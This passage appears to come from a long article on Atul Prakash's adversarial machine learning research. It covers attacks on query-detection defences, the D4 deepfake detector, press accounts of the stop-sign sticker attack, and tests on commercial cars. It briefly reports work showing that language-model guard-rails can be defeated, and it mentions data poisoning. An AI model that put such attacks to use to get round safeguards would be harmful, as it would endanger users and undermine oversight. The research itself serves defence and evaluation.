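The abstract's rise in attack success from "almost 0%" to "almost 100%" describes Blacklight. Existing attacks sometimes beat two other defences without being adapted, and one succeeded against IIoT-SDA 91% of the time. Three of the six adapted attacks succeeded half the time or less against Blacklight on ImageNet, but an attacker needs only one that works. At commercial prices, the extra queries cost between less than a dollar and about $18 per adversarial example. The fourth defence, the original one by Chen, Carlini and Wagner, bans accounts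 instead of rejecting queries. Two of the attacks got past it using an average of two or three accounts.

Raising Blacklight's similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 did not stop the six adapted attacks, all of which still succeeded more than 63% of the time. It also increased the share of legitimate queries blocked from 0.2% to 0.9%, which would be an increase from 2,000 to 9,000 a day for a service that receives a million legitimate queries daily. When Blacklight and PIHA ran together, one attack still succeeded 95% of the time.

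Feng and colleagues did not consider attackers who build the adversarial example on a copy of the model, and so send few suspicious queries, because other defences exist for that case. Their result is evidence against these four systems and simple variations on them. A future defence that reveals less when it rejects a query might do better. They suggested answering suspicious queries with random labels, but noted that an attacker might notice the randomness and that a wrong label for an unaltered picture is itself an error.

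### Splitting a picture's frequencies among detectors

Deepfakes are images, video or sound that a neural network has generated or altered, often to deceive. Deepfake detectors are mostly neural networks too, so an attacker can add a perturbation to a fake to help it pass as real. Mangaokar and Prakash criticised the state of the field in a 2022 article for the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*, "Dispelling Misconceptions and Characterizing the Failings of Deepfake Detection". The same year, the group released the first version of *D4* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2022), a detector designed with such attackers in mind. They assumed a black-box attacker because commercial detectors usually run as online services.

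One perturbation can fool several detectors at once, because detectors trained on the same pictures tend to rely on the same fragile features. D4 converts the picture into frequencies, which separate broad, gradual variation from fine detail, and gives each of its detectors a different set of them. Image generators leave traces across the whole spectrum, and the team found that a detector could do well with only about 6% of the frequencies, but not with a random 6% of the pixels.

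D4 divides the frequencies among four detectors with no overlap, trains each detector adversarially and combines their votes. It ranks the frequencies by how useful they are to an attacker and assigns them to the detectors in turn, so that none is weak.

An attacker now has to divide a limited perturbation among separate sets of frequencies. Suppose that n detectors are equally robust and that a single vote for "fake" is enough to flag a picture. The number of independent directions in which a perturbation can fool all of them is then roughly

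k ≈ ε²‖g‖² / (nγ²)

where ε is the largest perturbation allowed, g measures how sharply a detector's error rises as the picture changes, and γ is the rise needed to fool it. With four detectors, k is a quarter of what it would be for one of them alone. A black-box attacker is searching more or less blindly, so fewer directions should mean a longer search.

The team tested this with computer-generated pictures of bedrooms. They ran six attacks on 100 fakes, with up to 50,000 queries for each. Average precision, in the second column, measures how well a detector separates real pictures from unperturbed fakes.

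| Detector | Average precision | Success of the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDet (three detectors) | 100% | 100% |
| ARDD (three detectors) | 100% | 100% |
| ARDD with adversarial training | 100% | 97% |
| One detector, all frequencies | 98% | 93% |
| D4, four detectors | 93% | 28% |

The fourth row is the most informative comparison, because that detector had the same kind of adversarial training as D4 but did not split the frequencies. Splitting them reduced the best attack's success rate from 93% to 28%, but lowered precision on ordinary fakes by five points.

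D4 generalised well to new subjects. When it was trained on bedrooms and tested on faces, the best-performing attack succeeded 28% of the time or less, although precision fell to 78% for one of the three generators. D4 generalised less well to new generators. After training on one diffusion model (the type behind most modern image generators), it scored 70% and 79% on two others. On fakes from GANs, an older type of generator, it scored between 59% and 67%, when guessing would give about 50% on an even mix of real and fake images. Attack success stayed at 28% or below even there, but that is of limited use if the detector misses many unperturbed fakes.

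Hooda and colleagues acknowledged that D4 may fail against future generators that leave no traces in an image's frequency spectrum. They left white-box attacks to future work and did not test face swaps or video. Adding random noise to images, without any attack, lowered precision from 93% to 78%.

Later work has raised problems that D4 was not built to solve. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Deepfake Detectors Work in Reality?*, collected real-world face swaps and found that leading detectors did poorly on them. Super-resolution, a common way of sharpening images, caused much of the drop in performance without any adversarial perturbation. Layton (2024), in *SoK*, a study of deepfake datasets, criticised the usual measures of accuracy for hiding how detectors behave when the mix of real and fake changes. That criticism also applies to D4's average precision, since almost everything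 a real service checks may be genuine.

Raza (2026) complains more broadly in *The Deepfakes We Missed* that researchers concentrated on faked videos of public figures while most of the harm came from sexual images made by people the victims knew and from scams with cloned voices. D4 addresses neither directly, although a detector for generated images could help against some of the sexual images. Help Net Security's *Deepfake detection is losing ground to generative models* recommends treating detection as one signal among several, backed by procedures such as calling a known number before a large transfer.

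### Later work

According to Prakash's publication list, Mangaokar and colleagues reported in 2024 that attackers can also defeat the guard-rails meant to stop language models from producing harmful output. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists three by Prakash from 2025. One, with Feng, is about making vision models more robust when they are used rather than during training. Another, with Mangaokar and Hooda, uses poisoned data to discredit tests of whether a model was trained on a particular item. The third is about choosing smaller training sets. Physical attacks, stateful defences and deepfakes do not appear in any of the three titles. Feng and Mangaokar finished their doctorates that year and went to Google and Meta.

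## Public reception, Prakash's own statements and tests on commercial cars

In August 2017, several news sites described the stop-sign paper as an attack on cars. Autoblog (2017) wrote on 4 August that researchers had worked out "how to hack self-driving cars". Three days later, Inquirer (2017) ran the headline *Automated cars get confused by vandalized street signs*. SC Media reported in *Subtle manipulation of street signs can fool self-driving cars, researchers report* that the team had "tricked self-driving cars" into reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign in every test.

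The team had tested only classifiers on cropped frames of phone video, not a self-driving car. The security writer Bruce Schneier also put self-driving cars in the title of a blog post, *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (Schneier, 2017). A reader named Sean Colbath suggested a more accurate title: "Researchers find a way to fool a classifier that they themselves built". Colbath also noted that speed limit signs made up about a quarter of the training pictures, so the classifier might already lean towards that answer. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the team also got a classifier to read a right-turn sign as a stop sign two-thirds of the time.

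Some of the coverage was more careful. In *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars*, Morris (2017) told Fortune's readers that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed and that the team had trained its own model. He also repeated a caveat from the team's FAQ that the attack, without changes, would probably fail against the self-driving cars of the time. The caveat was easy to find because the team had printed the FAQ's address on the first page of its paper, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017).

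Evtimov and colleagues were less careful in their blog post that December about stickers that hide a sign from the detector YOLO. They wrote that a real autonomous vehicle "would not see the STOP, possibly leading to a crash at an intersection". Their evidence came from running YOLO on a video.

By September 2019, press claims about the work had grown. In *Computer Scientists Work To Fix Easily Fooled AI*, Temple-Raston (2019) told National Public Radio listeners that the team had fooled a system "while it was driving a car" and that two stickers were enough "to make a self-driving car run a stop sign". She explained that the researchers knew exactly how the classifier worked, but closed by saying that the sign "isn't fooling driverless cars anymore" because it was hanging in a museum. Nobody had shown that it ever fooled one.

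Even Somesh Jha, a computer scientist who has written several papers with Prakash, confused the two experiments. In *Teaching machine learning to check senses may avoid sophisticated attacks* (Barncard, 2020), a University of Wisconsin news item, he said that object detectors "would start seeing it is a speed limit sign". The classifiers labelled the stop sign as a speed limit sign, whereas the detectors missed it.

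### The sign in the Science Museum

The Science Museum in London showed the sign in *Driverless: Who is in control?*, a free exhibition that opened in June 2019. The University of Washington, where several of the team worked, announced the display in its Tech Policy Lab's *See our work on Adversarial Machine Learning at the Science Museum* (2019). In the notice, Earlence Fernandes, Prakash's former student, said the goal was "to identify security problems in self-driving car systems to make them safer".

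The Science Museum Group catalogues *US Stop Sign with adversarial examples* as an aluminium sign 762 mm across, altered to "confuse the computer within an autonomous vehicle". It also catalogued eight loose stickers. Accounts differ on which version of the sign visitors saw. Temple-Raston identified it as the one that classifiers had labelled Speed Limit 45, but Barncard described two narrow bands of coloured blobs, which matches the stickers made for YOLO.

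### What Prakash has said

Prakash has made few public statements about the work. National Public Radio interviewed Dawn Song of Berkeley, and the two university notices quoted Fernandes and Jha. None of the three pieces quoted Prakash.

Prakash's clearest statements are in the abstracts of two talks. The first was a keynote in December 2018 at ICISS (2018), an information systems security conference in Bengaluru. He wrote that physical systems were beginning to use neural networks in safety-critical situations such as autonomous driving, and that adversarial examples "could mislead these systems and cause dangerous situations". Much of this abstract's wording comes from the joint CVPR paper, so it is weak evidence of what he himself would emphasise.

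Prakash avoided the press's mistake by attributing the success rate of over 80% in the drive-by test to image classifiers, which he named, and writing only that recent results "suggest" that detectors are also susceptible. However, he called the two classifiers "state-of-the-art", which is a generous description of models the team had trained itself.

The second abstract, *Robust physical perturbation attacks and defenses for deep learning visual classifiers*, was for a 2022 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML. By then, Prakash described neural networks as "increasingly used" in safety-critical situations. He acknowledged that the stop-sign attack had relied on hand-placed stickers and full access to the model, and presented GRAPHITE as a way to develop and test defences.

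According to his CV, Prakash also spoke about the attack to car-security specialists at the ESCAR conference in Ypsilanti, Michigan, in June 2018. He later taught a graduate course on trustworthy machine learning with three of his doctoral students. Neither abstract covers AI risks beyond vision systems. His most direct public warning about a product is his 2016 comment on SmartThings.

### DARPA and the car companies

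According to Prakash's University of Michigan profile, the sticker work "inspired the DARPA GARD program". DARPA is the US military's research agency, and GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) was a four-year programme to develop defences against adversarial examples and other attacks that manipulate a model's inputs.

DARPA's account partly supports the claim. Its announcement, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), began the case for the programme with "a commonly cited example", a stop sign that machine learning in a self-driving car had misread as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Apart from the car, the details match the stop-sign paper, but DARPA named neither the paper nor the team. The call for proposals six days later, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), used stickers on a street sign to illustrate physical attacks. DARPA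 considered these attacks especially important because they bypass any defence that protects only data already inside the system.

DARPA's main argument in the call, however, was that researchers kept building defences against particular attacks, which others then broke. It wanted theory and defences that covered whole classes of attack. Hava Siegelmann, who ran the programme, gave Temple-Raston the military example of a sticker that makes a tank look like an ambulance so that guards open the gates. The stop sign clearly helped DARPA explain the programme, but these documents do not show that DARPA started the programme because of it.

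DARPA later funded Prakash. In May 2020, Barncard reported a $2.7 million grant to a team led by Jha, with Prakash as one of three co-investigators. Prakash's curriculum vitae lists a DARPA grant, "Enhancing ML Robustness Using Physical-world Constraints", from December 2019 to November 2023, with $199,590 received for the first year. The subject and four-year term suggest this was money from the GARD programme, although GARD appears in neither source.

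Jha explained the idea with the example of a stop sign that a car's camera misreads as a 45 mph sign. A laser scanner can detect that the sign is an octagon, and satellite positioning can show that the car is at a major junction, where a stop sign is more likely. An engineer at Voyage, a self-driving start-up, had proposed similar checks in August 2017, according to Autoblog.

Car and transport companies paid for related work. Prakash led a $220,000 project for Ford from 2019 to 2021 on how autonomous vehicles can make sound decisions when an attacker has tampered with their sensor inputs. Before that, he received $150,000 from Didi Labs, part of the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi, to make machine learning more robust.

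### Does the sign matter that much?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a car that misreads a stop sign will not necessarily crash. Signs fall over, and vandals cover or steal them, so a self-driving car has to cope with a missing stop sign whether or not anyone attacks its classifier. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had disputed the Illinois group's reassuring results the year before.

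Readers of Schneier's blog had raised the same point within hours of his post. One quoted a 1997 Washington Post report about three friends who stole road signs as a prank. A car later drove through a junction where a stop sign was missing, and a truck hit it, killing three teenagers. Another reader said that his Tesla had shown the right speed limit when ice made the sign unreadable. He attributed this to the car's record of where signs stand.

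The objection is strong against the claim that stickers give an attacker a new power to cause crashes, since stealing a sign can also make human drivers crash. But stickers differ from theft in two ways that weaken the objection. Stickers that look like graffiti might stay up for months, whereas drivers notice a missing sign and someone replaces it. A false speed limit also gives the car a wrong instruction instead of no instruction.

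### Tests on real cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis and colleagues tested printed adversarial signs on a car's production traffic sign recognition system, the complete product that detects signs and displays or acts on them. They reported that signs designed for other models could fool the system.

In February 2020, the security company McAfee got a Tesla to misread a speed limit with much less effort. According to Biometric Update's *Intel takes the lead on DARPA effort to end machine learning spoofing*, a piece of black tape on a 35 mph sign made the car's software read it as 85 mph. TechSpot's *DARPA taps Intel and Georgia Tech* describes the tape as a two-inch strip and adds that the car, a Model S, tried to drive 50 mph over the limit. This is better evidence of danger on the road than the stop-sign paper because the car acted on the mistake,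 but it involved only one make of car and a speed limit sign.

Researchers were slow to test complete systems. Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, whose simulated cars never ran the stickered stop sign, complained in 2023 that all the earlier papers on hiding objects from autonomous vehicles had measured only the effect on the AI component. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), Kevin Eykholt, joint first author of the stop-sign paper, and his co-authors argued more broadly that researchers too often assume an attacker can bypass any defence outside the model, when in practice the model is a small part of a larger system.

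The largest test on commercial cars also came from Irvine. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four unnamed vehicle models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They estimated that their results applied to at least 33.2% of the commercial sign recognition systems sold there in 2023. Only two of the earlier sticker and poster studies they reviewed had tested a commercial vehicle, and each had used a single model.

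They focused on hiding attacks, which stop the system from detecting a sign, and used a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. They chose three published methods that had already shown some transfer between models in physical tests: RP2, the method behind the original stop-sign stickers, and two later methods, SIB and FTE. They first rebuilt each attack and tested it on the academic model from its original paper.

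| Attack | Success rate in the original paper | Success rate when rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% |

The rebuilt attacks were therefore about as good as the originals or better, so poor copying cannot explain the results on the cars. Wang and colleagues tried 30 combinations of sign, attack method, vehicle and surrogate model (the public model used to design the pattern). The attack had no effect in 28 of them and worked every time in the other two, although the original paper for one of those two had reported a transfer rate below 20%. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

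The average would do little to reassure the owner of an affected car, because someone with a colour printer could reliably hide a certain sign from that car. But an attacker could not have used the published success rates to predict which combination would work, and would have had to test the stickers on the right vehicle first.

The attackers in these tests had no access to the car's model. Wang and colleagues considered this the most realistic case because manufacturers keep their systems closed and no general method exists for reverse engineering them. That weakens the stop-sign team's 2017 argument that an attacker could extract a close copy of the model from a car. The results do not show how the cars would perform against an attacker who had such a copy.

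### Why cars that remember signs are hard to blind

Wang and colleagues found one likely reason for the failures, which they called spatial memorisation. Once a commercial system has detected a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until the car has dealt with it, for example by driving past. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

To hide a sign from such a system, the stickers have to work at every moment when the car could detect it. To fake a sign, a pattern has to work only once. If an attack succeeds with probability p at each of n independent moments, the chances are

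hiding: pⁿ

faking: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If RP2's published 63.5% success rate applied independently at each of ten moments, the stickers would hide the sign at all ten only about 1% of the time (0.635¹⁰). A fake with the same success rate would almost always succeed at least once. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

| Success at each moment | Sign hidden at all ten | Fake detected at least once |
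|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.001% | 89% |
| 63.5% | 1.1% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 90% | over 99.9% |

On a real road, the moments are not independent, because frames taken a fraction of a second apart look much alike. An attack that works in one frame will often work in the next, so the chance of hiding a sign throughout can be well above 1%. That chance still cannot exceed the attack's success rate at the moment when it is least likely to work. In this calculation, a detection in the last few metres is also counted as a failed attack, though a car doing 30 mph would by then be too close to stop in time.

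Wang and colleagues built more detailed measures of success on the same principle and used them to reassess earlier work. The success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a published range of roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model. One design improvement that had seemed to raise success rates by more than 20 percentage points raised them by about one. They also proved that hiding a sign is never easier than faking one with this kind of memory, and calculated that the gap can exceed 93 percentage points.

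Faking a sign is therefore a more serious threat to these cars than hiding one. Ningfei Wang, the study's first author, told UC Irvine (2025) that the cars' memory made spoofing a stop sign "much easier than we expected". A car that brakes for a nonexistent stop sign could be hit from behind. However, the 30 combinations were all hiding attacks, so the size of the gap between the two kinds of attack was calculated rather than measured.

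The original stop-sign attack has elements of both kinds of attack, because the classifier had to miss the stop sign and report a speed limit in its place. In a car that remembers the signs it reads, one wrong reading could store a false 45 mph speed limit, but one correct reading during the same approach would also store the stop sign.
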